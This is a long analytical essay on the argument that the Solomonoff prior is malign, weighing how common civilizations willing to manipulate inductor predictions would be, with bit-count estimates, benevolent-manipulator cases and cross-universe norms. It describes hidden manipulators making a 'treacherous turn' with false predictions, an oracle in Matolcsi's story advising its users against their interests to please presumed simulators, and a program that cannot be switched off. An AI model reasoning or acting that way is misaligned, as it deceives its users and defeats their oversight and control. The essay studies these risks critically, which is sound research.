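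Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) make a similar argument about humanity. *No Easy Eutopia* asks how hard it would be to reach a future nearly as good as the best we could achieve. A limit on value would make this easier if a modest civilization could come close to the limit. But the universe is probably so large, and so full of other civilizations, that everything humanity does would change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that levels off is almost a straight line, so someone who accepts a limit on the value of the universe should treat humanity's contribution as linear in practice. The case for linearity is usually stronger when the total includes all computable universes, since one civilization's contribution is then likely to be an even smaller part of it.

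The approximation fails if the civilization's own universe makes up most of the total. Suppose its own universe is worth 1, no other universe contains anything it values yet, and any value beyond a total of 1 doesn't count. A success in the target universe would then add nothing, while using home resources for the manipulation would reduce the total, so the civilization would have no reason to act. It would also have no reason to act if other universes had already pushed the total well past the limit, but then it would have no reason to make anyone happy at home either.

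A civilization could instead apply the cap to the difference it makes itself, ignoring good things that others bring about. If it could reach this cap at home, it would gain nothing by influencing an inductor's user. If the cap were far beyond what its own universe could provide, its values would again be nearly linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have serious problems. Someone who holds one may reject an option that has at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching any given level of overall goodness, and a better chance of reaching some levels. This is a reason to doubt such views, although a civilization might hold one anyway.

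### Satisfied with the good, but not with the bad

A civilization may have as much happiness as it wants and still be troubled by suffering. Whether having enough happiness also satisfies its concern about suffering depends on how its values combine the two.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad to a future with 5 units of good and none of bad. Suppose that value stops rising at 5 units. A civilization that subtracts the bad before applying the cap gets 9 for the first future, which the cap reduces to 5, so it considers the two futures equally good. If it caps only the good and then subtracts the bad, the first future is worth 4 and the second is worth 5, and adding more good to the first would not raise its value.

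They find it more natural to count good and bad separately, and they doubt there is any meaningful limit on how bad things can be. If there were such a limit, someone who counted the two separately in a world already near it could accept vast additional suffering for a small benefit.

A civilization might want only a limited amount of happiness but have an insatiable desire to prevent suffering. It could make every life at home happy, with no suffering left to prevent, and find that nearly everything it still objects to is in other universes. If it cares about suffering there, it has a reason to influence users of Solomonoff inductors whose decisions could lead to suffering, even if it wants no more happiness, and it has the spare resources to try.

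### Whether the computers have a better use

A critic of Christiano's original argument objected that civilizations might prefer to use their computing power for something they valued directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves. The critic argued that to manipulate inductors, they would have to simulate many kinds of universe to find out which ones they cared about and where people used inductors for important decisions. They might also need to simulate their own universe to find a good output channel. They would gain very little from this, because many other civilizations with opposing values would be competing to influence the same prediction.

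Christiano had already said that the calculations would not take much computing power in total, since a civilization could run them once and send the results through many output channels. In reply to this objection, he conceded that he had been wrong to focus on the part of the simulation that runs in real time. He still thought the civilizations' task would be easy enough, but admitted that the question was complicated and that his post had not argued for his view. He was more concerned about cases in which accurate prediction depends on reproducing the exact history of the user's world. If that took too much computing power, the real universal prior might be safe once it had been given real data. People who only reasoned about the prior would still be at risk, because they could not tell whether a simulated history was exact either.

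He added that small universes don't need to have the resources for any of this, as long as some very large ones contain inhabitants who also care about small universes. This helps his case much more if values at home can be satisfied. If the home universe in the linear example were a million times larger, while the target universe and the computers needed to simulate it stayed the same size, the loss would be a million times smaller as a share of the home universe. But so would D, and the caring weight needed would still be 1 in 5,000. If a civilization wants every additional happy copy equally, the computers it would use on an inductor could make just as many copies in a large universe as in a small one. But a civilization that wants only a trillion happy copies can have them all in a large enough universe and still have computers left over.

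Christiano argued that the objection about competition is self-defeating. Each manipulator would get very little influence only if so many civilizations manipulated the prior that it was already malign. If few did, each would get a lot. He expected manipulators to end up with a large majority of the probability. He also expected rival civilizations to agree to use their influence for a compromise between their values, though he said this was a minority view. The critic accepted his answers.

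The critic may have conceded too much. Competition stops a civilization from manipulating the prior when the expected gain falls below the loss, but some civilizations would not try even without competitors. With the numbers used here, a linear civilization with a caring weight of 1 in 10,000 would rather make happy copies at home. If every capable civilization were like this, few would manipulate the prior, even though the influence available to each would remain large.

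The objection fails for a linear civilization that counts happy copies equally wherever they exist, at least while it has few competitors, because it expects to gain 5,000 times what it gives up. If 10,000 equally strong competitors divided the influence, p would fall from 0.01 to 0.000001 and the expected gain would be half the loss, so the civilization would do better to make copies at home. A civilization that already had all the copies it wanted at home, and cared even slightly about the user's universe, would still have a reason to try.

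## How common the motivating values would have to be

Only some civilizations would have a reason to manipulate an inductor. How few would be enough to make it unsafe depends on how much more weight it gives to programs that contain civilizations than to honest programs. If it gives them far more weight, a tiny minority of willing civilizations is enough.

### Rarity in bits

Let f be the fraction of capable civilizations that would act, counting each by the weight of its program. If every capable civilization acted, their programs would together outweigh the honest ones by some ratio R. If only the fraction f acts, the ratio falls to f × R. Halving a program's weight has the same effect as making it one bit longer, so rarity costs the manipulators

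log₂(1/f) bits

If one civilization in 100 would act, this is about 7 bits. If one in a million would, it is about 20 bits. The willing civilizations then control a share of the prediction equal to

f × R / (1 + f × R)

| Fraction that would act | Lead of 10 bits (R ≈ 1,000) | Lead of 20 bits (R ≈ 1 million) | Lead of 40 bits (R ≈ 1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.9% | 99.9999% | Almost 100% |
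| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 51% | 99.9999% |

If only one civilization in a million has the motive, the inductor is fairly safe with a lead of 10 bits, but that rarity makes hardly any difference with a lead of 40 bits.

Rarer motivating values also make the shortest program with a willing civilization longer. Adding 20 bits of detail to a universe's starting conditions gives about a million versions of its program. If one civilization in a million would act, roughly one of these versions contains a civilization that does. The shortest program with a willing civilization is therefore likely to be about 20 bits longer than the shortest program with any civilization.

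*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* implies that 20 bits is trivial. Of the million bytes that Mark Xu expects a program to need, at most 1,000 describe a universe with a civilization. The rest can specify other properties of that universe, including ones that make its inhabitants want to influence this particular decision. So even if the motive were rarer than anyone has suggested, its rarity would not matter.

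A commenter objected that the civilization's program competes with the honest program, not with the raw data. Xu answered that the million bytes already refers to the data in their most compressed form. That is fair, but it means the honest program needs a million bytes too. Most of them presumably describe accidents of the user's history, which a civilization also has to match. The civilization can leave out only the bits that distinguish the user from everyone whose decisions don't matter, which number 30 to 40 by Xu's own figures. Even if its program needed no extra bits for anything else, a motive found in one civilization in a million would use up about 20 of those bits.

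### Cohen's guess of one in a million

Near the end of the 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, Michael Cohen guessed how many bits each part of the story would require. He also gave ranges that he was 50 percent confident would contain his best guess after another hour of thought.

| What has to happen | Best guess (bits) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet begun its output | 18 | 10–30 |
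| The civilization guesses correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| It decides to reproduce the data of important users | 15 | 8–35 |
| It decides to make a treacherous turn | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total** | **96** | |

The decisions to reproduce the data and then to lie depend on motive, and together they account for 20 bits. Cohen listed them separately because he thought most civilizations that tried to influence their output would be trying to survive. Christiano pointed out that 20 bits means only one civilization in a million would try to influence the prior this way. He called this "surprisingly low but not totally indefensible", and said it depended on exactly how many resources the influence required. Adding the low ends of Cohen's ranges gives 9 bits, or about one civilization in 500, and adding the high ends gives 47 bits, or about one in 140 trillion.

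Cohen compared his total with the length of a competing program that contains no civilization, and so nobody who might lie. This program searches possible universes for data that matter to important decisions and prints what it finds, so it also gets the benefit of ignoring unimportant users. Cohen guessed that it would take 30 bits, with a range of 18 to 100, which makes it 66 bits shorter than his best guess for manipulation. He later lowered his figure for controlling the output from 40 bits to 25, which reduces the gap to 51. If every civilization wanted to manipulate inductors, the 20 bits for motive would disappear, but the competing program would still be 31 bits shorter. How common the motive is could therefore change which program is shorter only if Cohen's other figures are much too high.

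Christiano, by contrast, expected that a program searching possible universes for signals that civilizations had built to be noticed would be simpler than one searching for important decisions. Cohen thought, very tentatively, that the two kinds of search differ in complexity by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

Christiano's version also makes the rarity of the motivating values matter less. Civilizations that don't care about the prior don't build such signals, so a program that looks for signals skips them. As he noted, this largely avoids the penalty for requiring that a civilization decide to influence the prior. One willing civilization in a million could be enough if the program searches widely enough to find it.

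A commenter on Xu's post complained that nobody was trying to estimate the central quantities: how many universes full of civilizations there are among programs below a given length, and how many people who use the prior to make decisions. Cohen's table is a partial answer, but its figures are guesses from a forum discussion.

### Whether one willing civilization is enough

Xu describes the argument as "closer to an existence claim than a for-all claim". Most civilizations may be too complicated or uninterested, but the prior is malign if a single suitable universe contains a civilization that wants to influence ours. That universe needs to be simple only compared with other programs that predict the data equally well.

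There are infinitely many programs, so a willing civilization very probably exists in one of them. But its program must also be short enough. If each candidate has a chance f of being willing, finding a willing one should take about 1/f candidates, checked in order of program length. The number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit, so this typically adds about log₂(1/f) bits to the program's length. Xu's existence claim and the calculation with fractions therefore usually give the same answer.

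The chance that a user faces manipulation depends partly on how many universes are simple enough to compete for that user's prediction. If there are only 10, and each has a 1 percent chance of containing a willing civilization, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent. With 1,000 such universes, it is almost certain. With only 10, the user will probably face no manipulation, but if there is any, it may come from a civilization with nearly complete control over the prediction.

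The chances that different civilizations act may also not be independent. Civilizations could all reach the same philosophical conclusion about other universes, in which case either most of them act or none do. If the two outcomes are equally likely, adding a million more universes doesn't bring the risk above 50 percent. Having more civilizations makes it more likely that some are unusual, but it does much less to make up for a mistake about what they all have in common.

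A civilization's willingness to interfere also depends on the decision being made, so the fraction that matters to a user is the fraction of civilizations that would interfere with that user. That fraction is much higher for someone about to choose goals for the entire future than for someone settling a question about poetry.

### Weak concern and acting at random

Christiano suggests that a civilization with weak concern could act with a probability of only 1 percent. This would have the same effect as one civilization in 100 always acting, so the penalty is about 7 bits.

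Cohen objected that the benefit shrinks along with the cost. Someone who finds a $100 pair of shoes too expensive could buy them with a probability of 1 percent. This lowers the expected price to $1, but it also lowers the chance of getting the shoes to 1 percent, so they are no better value than before.

Christiano replied that influence is not proportional to weight. If the civilizations' programs outweigh the honest ones by 1,000 to 1, they control 99.9 percent of the prediction. Halving the civilizations' probability of acting would halve the resources they expect to use, but it would reduce the ratio only to 500 to 1 and their share to 99.8 percent. If they acted with a probability of 1 percent, they would still control about 91 percent.

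This can give a civilization with weak concern a reason to act. In the earlier example, an attempt cost 0.000001, and a civilization that gave the target universe a caring weight of 1 in 10,000 could expect to gain only 0.0000005, so it had no reason to try. Suppose it has a lead of 1,000 to 1 and its chance of success is proportional to its share of the prediction. If it acts with a probability of 1 percent, its expected cost falls to 0.00000001, but its expected gain falls only to about 0.00000045, which is 45 times the cost. With smaller probabilities still, the caring weight it needs falls from 1 in 5,000 to just over 1 in 5 million.

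The size of the lead therefore affects f itself. When the lead is large, civilizations that care very little have a reason to act, so more are willing. With no lead, influence is roughly proportional to weight, and Cohen's comparison with the shoes is right.

The saving comes from the many programs that contain the same civilization. Its random choice turns out differently in different programs, and the inductor adds up all of them. Christiano acknowledged that the saving could also disappear if other civilizations were competing for the same prediction, since a civilization that acted less often would lose influence to them. The saving requires the user to reason about the civilization's policy, including its probability of acting.

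Cohen also had a more general complaint about arguments of this kind. At each step, Christiano has the civilization do something that isn't sensible goal-directed behavior and points out that this takes only a few bits. By the end, Cohen said, almost all of the explanation comes from those bits rather than from the civilization's goals. This seems right about any step that requires a civilization to act against its own interests. But acting at random serves its interests if it has the lead that Christiano assumes, because it then gets more from the resources it uses.

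### What competition favours

The fraction f depends on what civilizations value, and we have observed only one civilization, our own. People base their claims about others on general theories of evolution and competition, or on extrapolation from humans.

Evolution cannot directly favour a wish to improve other universes, because nothing gained there can help the individual who has the wish leave more descendants. But the wish can arise as a side effect. A species may evolve sympathy because cooperation is useful, generalize it into a principle about everyone who can suffer, and later realize that the principle also covers beings in other universes.

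Competition to settle space might remove values that favor manipulating inductors, since resources spent on inductors can't be used for expansion. But this effect would probably be weak. Suppose two factions each double their resources 100 times, and one loses a millionth of its resources at each doubling to studying inductors (the figures are invented). That faction ends up only 0.01 percent smaller than its rival. It can avoid even this loss by finishing its expansion before it studies inductors.

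Values that slow expansion are at a greater disadvantage. A faction that wants to avoid causing suffering may have to check each new settlement before building it. It can't check afterwards, because the harm would already have happened. If the checks use 1 percent of its resources at each doubling, then after about 100 doublings it will be little more than a third the size of a rival that skips them. So competition may favour civilizations that want a lot of something and have few scruples about how they get it.

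We can't infer from this whether they also want it in other universes. Factions that care about other universes would expand at the same speed as factions that care only about their own, as with the two paperclip maximizers.

A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* thinks that evolved beings would not care at all about influencing other universes. According to the commenter, they care about what distinguishes them from their neighbours, and their values are mostly directed against those of other members of their own species. A short program could not contain these distinguishing traits, so its inhabitants could at most bring their general type of life into our universe. The commenter compares this to humans spending a billion years tricking God into recreating slime moulds after we are dead, and thinks a war over what to output would be more likely than a joint effort.

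The point about short programs is weak. The program specifies only the laws and starting conditions, but the civilization can write a message as detailed as it likes, including the traits that set its members apart from their neighbours. Xu replied that such beings care about their values even after their own deaths, that they need to do the calculations only once, and that trade without contact makes war unlikely.

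None of these replies shows that evolved values extend beyond the home universe. Many rivalries are about rank, and someone who wants to be richer than the neighbours gains nothing from events in a universe where those neighbours don't exist. If most civilizations cared mainly about rank, f could be very small. But human politics is full of rivalry too, and some humans still send money to strangers they will never meet. The commenter's description probably fits most of what evolved beings want, but f would be negligible only if the description fit almost everything they want, at least among civilizations with spare resources or a large lead.

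A willing minority might also be unable to act. Cohen imagines that one inhabitant in 1,000 is eccentric enough to care about the prior. He expects that the output depends on the most complex and interesting features of the whole society, and that the other 999 would not let the eccentrics reshape those. They might not mind if the eccentrics could build a transmitter in a special corner of the universe instead. Christiano thinks that the best channels, such as unusual high-energy experiments, take far fewer resources than reshaping a society. If he is right, a civilization in which nearly everyone is indifferent could still manipulate an inductor, and f would have to include civilizations with a small but unobstructed group of enthusiasts.

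### Whether reflection widens concern

Over the centuries, many people have come to care about a wider range of others, including foreigners and animals. If this is what happens when intelligent beings reflect on their values, they might eventually care about people in other universes too. The commenter who asked Xu why anyone would care about other universes raised this possibility, and agreed that it might show that we *should* care about the people in them. But the commenter doubted that this would lead to action, because influencing the prior is an extremely indirect way to change a universe we know very little about, whereas someone who buys malaria nets for a distant country knows roughly what the nets will do. Xu saw no fundamental difference between direct and indirect influence, except in the expected value.

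Xu thinks the malaria-net comparison concerns only p, the chance of success, and not caring weights. An advanced civilization might know far more about the target universe than the commenter does, which would shrink the difference. But the expanding circle is uncertain evidence, because it describes one species over a short part of its history, when trade, travel and television brought people into contact with those they came to care about. Civilizations in separate universes have no such contact. Reflection might also persuade a civilization that caring about other universes is a mistake.

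The people who have written about the question are not a representative sample either. Xu cares about other universes at least a little, but few people ask themselves whether they do, and those who write about it on a decision theory forum are probably unusual.

Reflection could reduce f in another way. Xu suggests that how humans reason is some evidence about how others reason. If we conclude that the universal prior is malign and refuse to base decisions on it, civilizations elsewhere may do the same. Then there would be no users to influence, and even a civilization that cares deeply about every universe would have no reason to try to manipulate the prior. Xu points out that this argument fails if some users don't see the danger or can't coordinate to avoid it. For example, people with enormous computing power might start relying on a close approximation of the prior as soon as somebody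 invented it.

### Making up for the civilizations that abstain

Wei Dai argues that civilizations that abstain from manipulation hardly matter, in a comment Cole Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Dai imagines a civilization whose universe has the same laws as the user's but different starting conditions. It builds a trillion physical reconstructions of the user's world, each with hidden nanobots that can interfere at a crucial moment. A program can then produce the user's data by reading the sensor in any reconstruction, and Dai thinks each such program would be about as long as the one that reads the real sensor.

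Some civilizations won't or can't run these simulations, but Dai says the number of simulations more than makes up for them. If Dai is right that there would be a trillion reconstructions, they add about 40 bits, since a trillion is about 2^40. That would make up for the motive's rarity even if only one civilization in a trillion had it. Dai supposes the motive is much more common, with a civilization at the user's stage of development fairly likely to later want to run such simulations.

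In the comments on the same post, Wyeth denies that running a trillion simulations multiplies a civilization's weight by a trillion. Either position could be right, depending on where the civilization puts the simulations. A program has to contain an address specifying where in the universe to read, and the combined weight of all the addresses in one universe cannot be more than 1. Suppose that an ordinary place has a 60-bit address. A trillion simulations in ordinary places then have a combined weight of about 2^40 × 2^−60 = 2^−20. One simulation at a conspicuous place with a 20-bit address has the same weight. A civilization that can reach such a place gains only about one bit by adding the trillion ordinary simulations, while a civilization that can't reach one gains almost 40 bits by running a trillion simulations instead of one.

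Wyeth remains doubtful about the argument as a whole because it needs so many things to be true at once. The civilization's universe has to meet several demands:

- Its program must be short.
- Intelligent life must evolve there. If the program had to describe intelligence explicitly, it could point straight to the user's predictor instead.
- Life must probably evolve fairly early, because an address at a very late time may be long. (Wyeth credits this point to Abram Demski.)
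- Its inhabitants must care very much about influencing other universes.
- They must have a great deal of computing power.
- They may have to coordinate with other manipulators. This could be hard, since civilizations in computable universes can't consult the universal prior to find out about one another.

The user's universe must also be computable, and preferably simple, and somebody in it must be able to reason about the civilization, which Wyeth presumes is difficult. Even if all this holds, Wyeth thinks the civilization's program starts without a large advantage and loses weight over time, and guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

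Giving each of the eight items on the list its own improbability and multiplying them together would be a mistake, because some of them apply to the honest program too. If each item added 3 bits, the total would be 24, but the honest program also needs the user's universe to be computable, for instance, and is also shorter if that universe is simple. The requirement that the program be short is already counted when the lengths are compared. Only the requirement that the inhabitants care very much is wholly about values, and how much they must care depends on how much they would have to give up, as the example of random action shows.

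### Estimating what other civilizations want

In a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, calls the subject that would settle these questions "metacosmology". It would study which universes with simple laws produce intelligent life, and how minds and civilizations are distributed among them. Nobody could work out in detail what happens in each universe, but Kosoy thinks it may be possible to estimate some statistical properties of the whole collection.

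Kosoy explains the idea with a story. An immensely intelligent being wakes up in a chalk circle, surrounded by wizards who have summoned it to save their world. It soon learns how, but it can't understand why it is this being and not a milkmaid or a patch of seawater. It develops metacosmology and discovers that civilizations in many simple universes would want to simulate a world like this one from its point of view. The simulation hypothesis adds little to the being's understanding of the world's laws, but it explains very well why the being finds itself in the summoned role. The being also now has an estimate of what the simulators want, and it starts giving them that.

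Metacosmology would make it possible to estimate f. It would also help civilizations manipulate users, because a user who can work out what a civilization wants may respond to it without receiving any message. One commenter doubted they could ever be more than 95 percent confident in a metacosmological argument, because they could always question whether this was the right way to think at all. Kosoy replied that this reaction comes from not knowing any metacosmology, and asked the commenter to imagine that it explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain. Such an explanation would be impressive evidence, but nobody yet knows how to do metacosmology.

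A second story shows what a user could lose if civilizations with other values are more common. In David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), humanity must choose between fighting its alien neighbours and accepting their territorial demands. It asks a superintelligent oracle which choice the human president will approve of ten years later. By any normal calculation, the answer is war. But the oracle reasons that advanced civilizations could easily run millions of short simulations of an oracle at a moment like this, so it is probably in one of them. It also finds that human values are unusual among civilizations and that the aliens' values are more typical, so it concludes that the simulators will probably reward advice that favours the aliens. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

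Matolcsi's version doesn't depend on program lengths, so the effect of rarity is easy to calculate. If one civilization in 1,000 runs such simulations, and each of those civilizations runs a million for every real moment of decision, simulated moments still outnumber real ones by 1,000 to 1. If only one civilization in a million does so, there are as many simulated moments as real ones.

Once the simulated moments are in the majority, the outcome depends on how the simulators' values are divided. Suppose that 99 percent of the oracle's prediction comes from simulators and 1 percent from the real world, where war is the right answer. If 51 percent of the simulators favour the aliens, about 50.5 percent of the prediction supports giving in and 49.5 percent supports war, so humanity gives up its territory. If only 50.2 percent favour the aliens, the real world's 1 percent is enough to change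 the answer to war.

Matolcsi says in the story that human values could instead have been more common than the aliens'. In the comments, he calls the oracle's inference about the aliens speculative. But he expects a superintelligence with a lot of computing power to learn at least something about what simulators tend to want, and he thinks that is enough for the argument. A critic replied that it would learn nothing useful, because almost any goal gives a civilization a reason to acquire more resources and influence, so the fact that someone is running simulations is about equally good evidence for every goal.

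The critic is right that the existence of a simulation is weak evidence of its makers' goals, but the oracle could also study how life evolves and which societies survive, perhaps by running its own simulations. Any regularity it found would make some goals more likely than others. Matolcsi also points out that nearly all simulators, whatever their values, would want the user to hand over power to an AI that works out the distribution of simulators' values as well as it can and then serves those values. A user who received this request would learn which values are common only after giving up control.

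## Benevolent civilizations: whether they would intervene, and whether that would be safe

In his exchange with Michael Cohen, Paul Christiano imagined a kind manipulating civilization that wanted more human flourishing in the user's universe. A user might hope that such a civilization would do no harm, or would even help. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the civilization's kindness consists of.

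### Three meanings of benevolence

A paternalistic civilization promotes what it thinks is good. A helpful civilization promotes what the inductor's users want. A respectful civilization leaves the users to decide for themselves, even if it expects them to decide badly. All three would often do the same thing, because people tend to want what is good for them and to choose what they want.

Suppose, however, that the users have written two programs, A and B, and plan to let one run their economy and defences. They have appointed a committee to study both for ten years and then type the name of the safe one, meaning the one that people can always switch off. The users don't want to wait, so they ask the inductor to predict what the committee will type. The committee would type A, because B would stop anyone from switching it off.

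A paternalistic civilization may still prefer B, perhaps because it believes that B would fill the users' galaxy with happy people, while A would leave most of it empty. It then has the same motive as a civilization that wants paperclips to exist anywhere. With the earlier figures, it still expects to gain 0.005 and lose 0.000001 by acting. If it dislikes lying but treats the lie as a harm of limited size, it subtracts that harm from D. A harm of 0.1 would reduce D from 0.5 to 0.4, and the expected gain to 0.004.

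A helpful civilization would leave the answer as A if the users would be happier with A on the whole. Accurate predictions usually serve people well, and the honest programs already supply them, so the civilization has reason to give a false answer only when doing so would leave the users better off by their own standards.

For example, suppose that A passes the committee's test but will fail to stop a plague that kills half the population. B would stop the plague, but it fails the test only because its off switch sometimes sticks. The committee doesn't know about the plague. The users would choose B if they knew everything, so a helpful civilization might print B. But they built an inductor because they want truthful predictions, so the civilization has to judge whether they would forgive a false one. It also has to decide whose wishes count. If the users want to know which program would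 best subdue their neighbours, a civilization that helps them would harm the neighbours.

A respectful civilization would not print B in either case. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) describes parents who hope that their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that guarantees it, but they might decline, while still hoping, because this would be overbearing or would disrespect the child's autonomy. A civilization could likewise care a great deal about what the users choose and still refuse to choose for them.

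In the plague example, this restraint means that half the population dies. The civilization can't even send a warning, because the inductor is predicting what the committee will type, and "A, but beware of the plague" would be a wrong prediction even though the warning is true.

A civilization can treat respect for users' right to decide as a limit on its own conduct or as a goal to promote. If it is only a limit, the civilization abstains. If the civilization wants users everywhere to decide without interference, its values extend to other universes and give it a reason to act, which it can do by printing the honest answer. Suppose that hostile programs outweigh honest ones by 99 to 1, so the honest answer gets 1 percent of the prediction. If respectful civilizations with 100 times the hostile programs' weight also print the honest answer, its share rises to about 99 percent. They don't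 need to know whether a user is under attack, because if there is no attack, their output agrees with the honest programs. They do have to simulate the user's world, as a manipulator does.

A civilization that wants to promote non-interference can have a reason to lie. If it wants as many decisions as possible to be made freely, it has a reason to give one false answer that would prevent a tyrant from overruling millions of later decisions.

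Cohen mentioned a gentler kind of influence in the same exchange. Someone who wanted decision-makers in other universes to believe that virtue is rewarded could reward virtuous people nearby. Whatever a program reads from this universe would then be more likely to support that belief, though he expected the effect to be very slight. This method requires no false predictions, because the person makes the belief true where they live.

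### Whether civilizations would share norms of restraint

Users would be safer if most powerful civilizations were respectful. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, thinks civilizations with no contact could still arrive at common norms, roughly as moral philosophers do, by working out what anyone who thought about the matter would accept. He thinks they wouldn't need to simulate one another, because each could write out an argument about what the others would agree to, which takes much less computing power.

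Critch expects many of these norms to concern boundaries, such as a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border. Outsiders should cross these only with the consent of those inside. Two of his example norms apply directly to inductors. One is that if you let others affect your beliefs, they should give you beliefs that are true and helpful. The other is that civilizations with no causal contact with us should get our consent before invading our surroundings with copies of themselves or other artifacts. A civilization that prints B breaks the first norm, and one that tricks users into building replicas of its members breaks both.

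It may seem circular for each civilization to follow a norm because the others do. To show that this reasoning can reach a conclusion, Critch cites a theorem called Payor's Lemma. Let x be the statement "everyone follows the norm", and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose we can prove that

□(□x → x) → x

In words, everyone will follow the norm if there is a proof that its being provable would make it true. The lemma states that x is then provable too. The proof is short:

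1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, it is true whether or not anyone can prove it.
2. □x → □(□x → x). By step 1, a proof of x can be extended to a proof of □x → x.
3. □x → x. This combines step 2 with the assumption.
4. □(□x → x). Step 3 has a proof, so it is provable.
5. x. This combines step 4 with the assumption.

No civilization has to go first, and none has to simulate the others. But the proof doesn't depend on the content of the norm, so the same five steps would work if x were "everyone manipulates every inductor they can". The lemma shows how civilizations that are already conditionally willing to follow a norm can come to follow it, but not whether they are willing or which norm they would choose.

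Critch's separate reason for expecting norms about boundaries is that moral beings need boundaries to exist and function, so most would find such norms agreeable. This is plausible for norms that protect the civilizations agreeing to them, but it is less clear that those civilizations would also protect users who can do nothing for them in return. Critch also accepts that such norms do not enforce themselves. People often treat each other badly, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey these norms.

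Bostrom thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate reality at the largest scale, including any other universes. Its members might share norms because advanced societies tend to converge on the same values, or because each member predicts what the others will do and adjusts its conduct. He also allows that they might be in conflict or fail to coordinate.

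Even if civilizations agree with each other, they may not agree to leave users of Solomonoff inductors alone. One possible route to convergence that Bostrom describes is that AI systems whose makers fail to give them the intended goals might nearly all end up with similar unintended ones. A host made up of such systems could agree completely in wanting every universe filled with the same worthless thing.

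A kind host might also want influence. Bostrom suggests that it may care what happens in regions it doesn't control. He also suggests that it may want us to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because such an AI would be better than we are at working out what the host's norms require and following them. He tentatively concludes that the host would dislike delays that greatly raise the chance that we never build it. If users asked an inductor whether to build superintelligence now or wait, a host with these preferences could have a reason to favour a misleading answer.

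Norms are also hard to enforce across universes, because nobody can go to another universe to punish a violator. Critch suggests that civilizations could refuse certain kinds of trade, as countries do with an embargo. This could deter some manipulation, because a civilization with a motive to manipulate inductors usually cares about other universes and so has something to lose there. For example, if trading partners in other universes make paperclips worth 0.01 to a paperclip maximizer, the maximizer would be foolish to give up that trade for an expected gain of 0.005 from manipulation. But the partners have to be able to predict that the maximizer would manipulate inductors, and a civilization powerful enough to get what it wants alone has little need for partners.

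The civilizations that set the norms may not give users much say either. Bostrom lists several ways the host might count votes, including one per person, one per civilization and one per joule of free energy. If votes depend on energy, the inhabitants of a single planet will have almost no influence on the norms meant to protect them.

Even a popular norm of abstaining might not protect users, since one willing civilization in a million is enough if manipulators' lead over the honest programs is large. A norm that required civilizations to print honest answers would be much more effective, because each violator would then be opposed by 999,999 civilizations of equal weight. But each of those civilizations would have to simulate the users' world, and those that simulated it badly could make matters worse. Bostrom similarly argues that outsiders who try to calm a conflict can be useful to both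 sides, but only if they have restraint, wisdom and skill, because clumsy meddling can do harm.

### Why a well-meant lie can be dangerous

Suppose the paternalistic civilization succeeds and the users run B. The users believe they can switch B off, so they may not build other safeguards, and they may trust it with weapons they would otherwise have withheld.

When the committee types A ten years later, the inductor eliminates the civilization's program. If B has turned out worse than the civilization expected, the civilization can no longer use that program to fix the problem, and it may never learn that there was one. By contrast, a doctor who lies to a patient for the patient's own good can at least see the result and change the treatment.

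The users also can't tell whether the answer came from a kind civilization or a hostile one. Until the decision, both have printed the same data, since any mismatch would have eliminated them. That record therefore leaves the odds between them where they were:

odds of kind to hostile after the data = odds of kind to hostile before the data

Here the odds count each civilization by its weight on this user's data. The answer itself may be no more informative. A civilization that wants paperclips could also prefer B, because a program that nobody can switch off is useful for almost any goal.

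A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that manipulators can wait for important decisions on which users get no feedback. The commenter agrees that the problem would not matter if users could get feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a disaster. With that much feedback, users could also learn to recognize a kind civilization. But they are most vulnerable when they cannot check, so they would have to trust that the civilization is kind.

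Users could refuse to do anything that looks terrible, but they would then also refuse kind acts that look terrible. In another discussion under Xu's post, a commenter was confident that no argument about the distribution of civilizations across universes would persuade them to stab their family. Vanessa Kosoy asked them to suppose that the argument made them highly confident that they were in a simulation, where the victims would come back to life and the whole family would go to heaven. She compared the stabbing to surgery, which also looks like harm to someone who doesn't know its purpose. But a hostile simulator would want its victims to accept the same reasoning, so the comparison doesn't help them tell whether the simulator is benevolent or hostile.

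The users therefore need a single policy for both. Suppose that following a kind civilization's false answer gains them 10 on average, and following a hostile one's loses them 100. If k is the share of the influence that is kind, accepting it is worthwhile only if

10k > 100(1 − k)

which means that k must be above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

The universal prior gives users no reason to expect such a high share. A program gets its weight from being short, and its inhabitants affect the prediction only if they are willing to act. Suppose that 1,000 capable civilizations have programs of equal length. Of these, 900 are respectful and abstain. Another 90 are paternalistic, but 60 of them also abstain because they dislike lying. The other 10 are indifferent to the users, and all of them act. The indifferent civilizations are 1 percent of the total but a quarter of the 40 that act.

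Some of the paternalistic civilizations would also do harm by mistake, because their values would differ slightly from those of the people they meant to help. A small difference matters little when a decision can be revised, as when a friend with nearly the same tastes orders your lunch. But if a decision fixes the goals that will govern the whole future, a small difference in values affects everything that happens afterwards, and nobody can correct it.

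How much this matters depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose users care about ten things, including freedom, friendship and variety, and a civilization's preferred future achieves 90 percent of each. That future is 90 percent as good as it could have been if the ten values add, but only about 35 percent as good (0.9^10) if they multiply, because a failure in one spoils the rest.

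Even 35 percent may be an improvement for users who were about to destroy themselves, though it is a disaster for users who would otherwise have done well. A civilization that simulates the users' world might know better than the users do which group they are in. This is a real argument for paternalism, but users can't rely on it if they can't identify the civilization.

### What users might gain

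Another commenter on Xu's post suggested that the influence of other civilizations could be "a feature, not a bug". The commenter argued that if you want the right values and can learn what agents in many possible universes value, you should move your values towards theirs, and the universal prior would let you do this without extra effort. Xu agreed that this might be an advantage for a moral realist, someone who thinks there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone believes.

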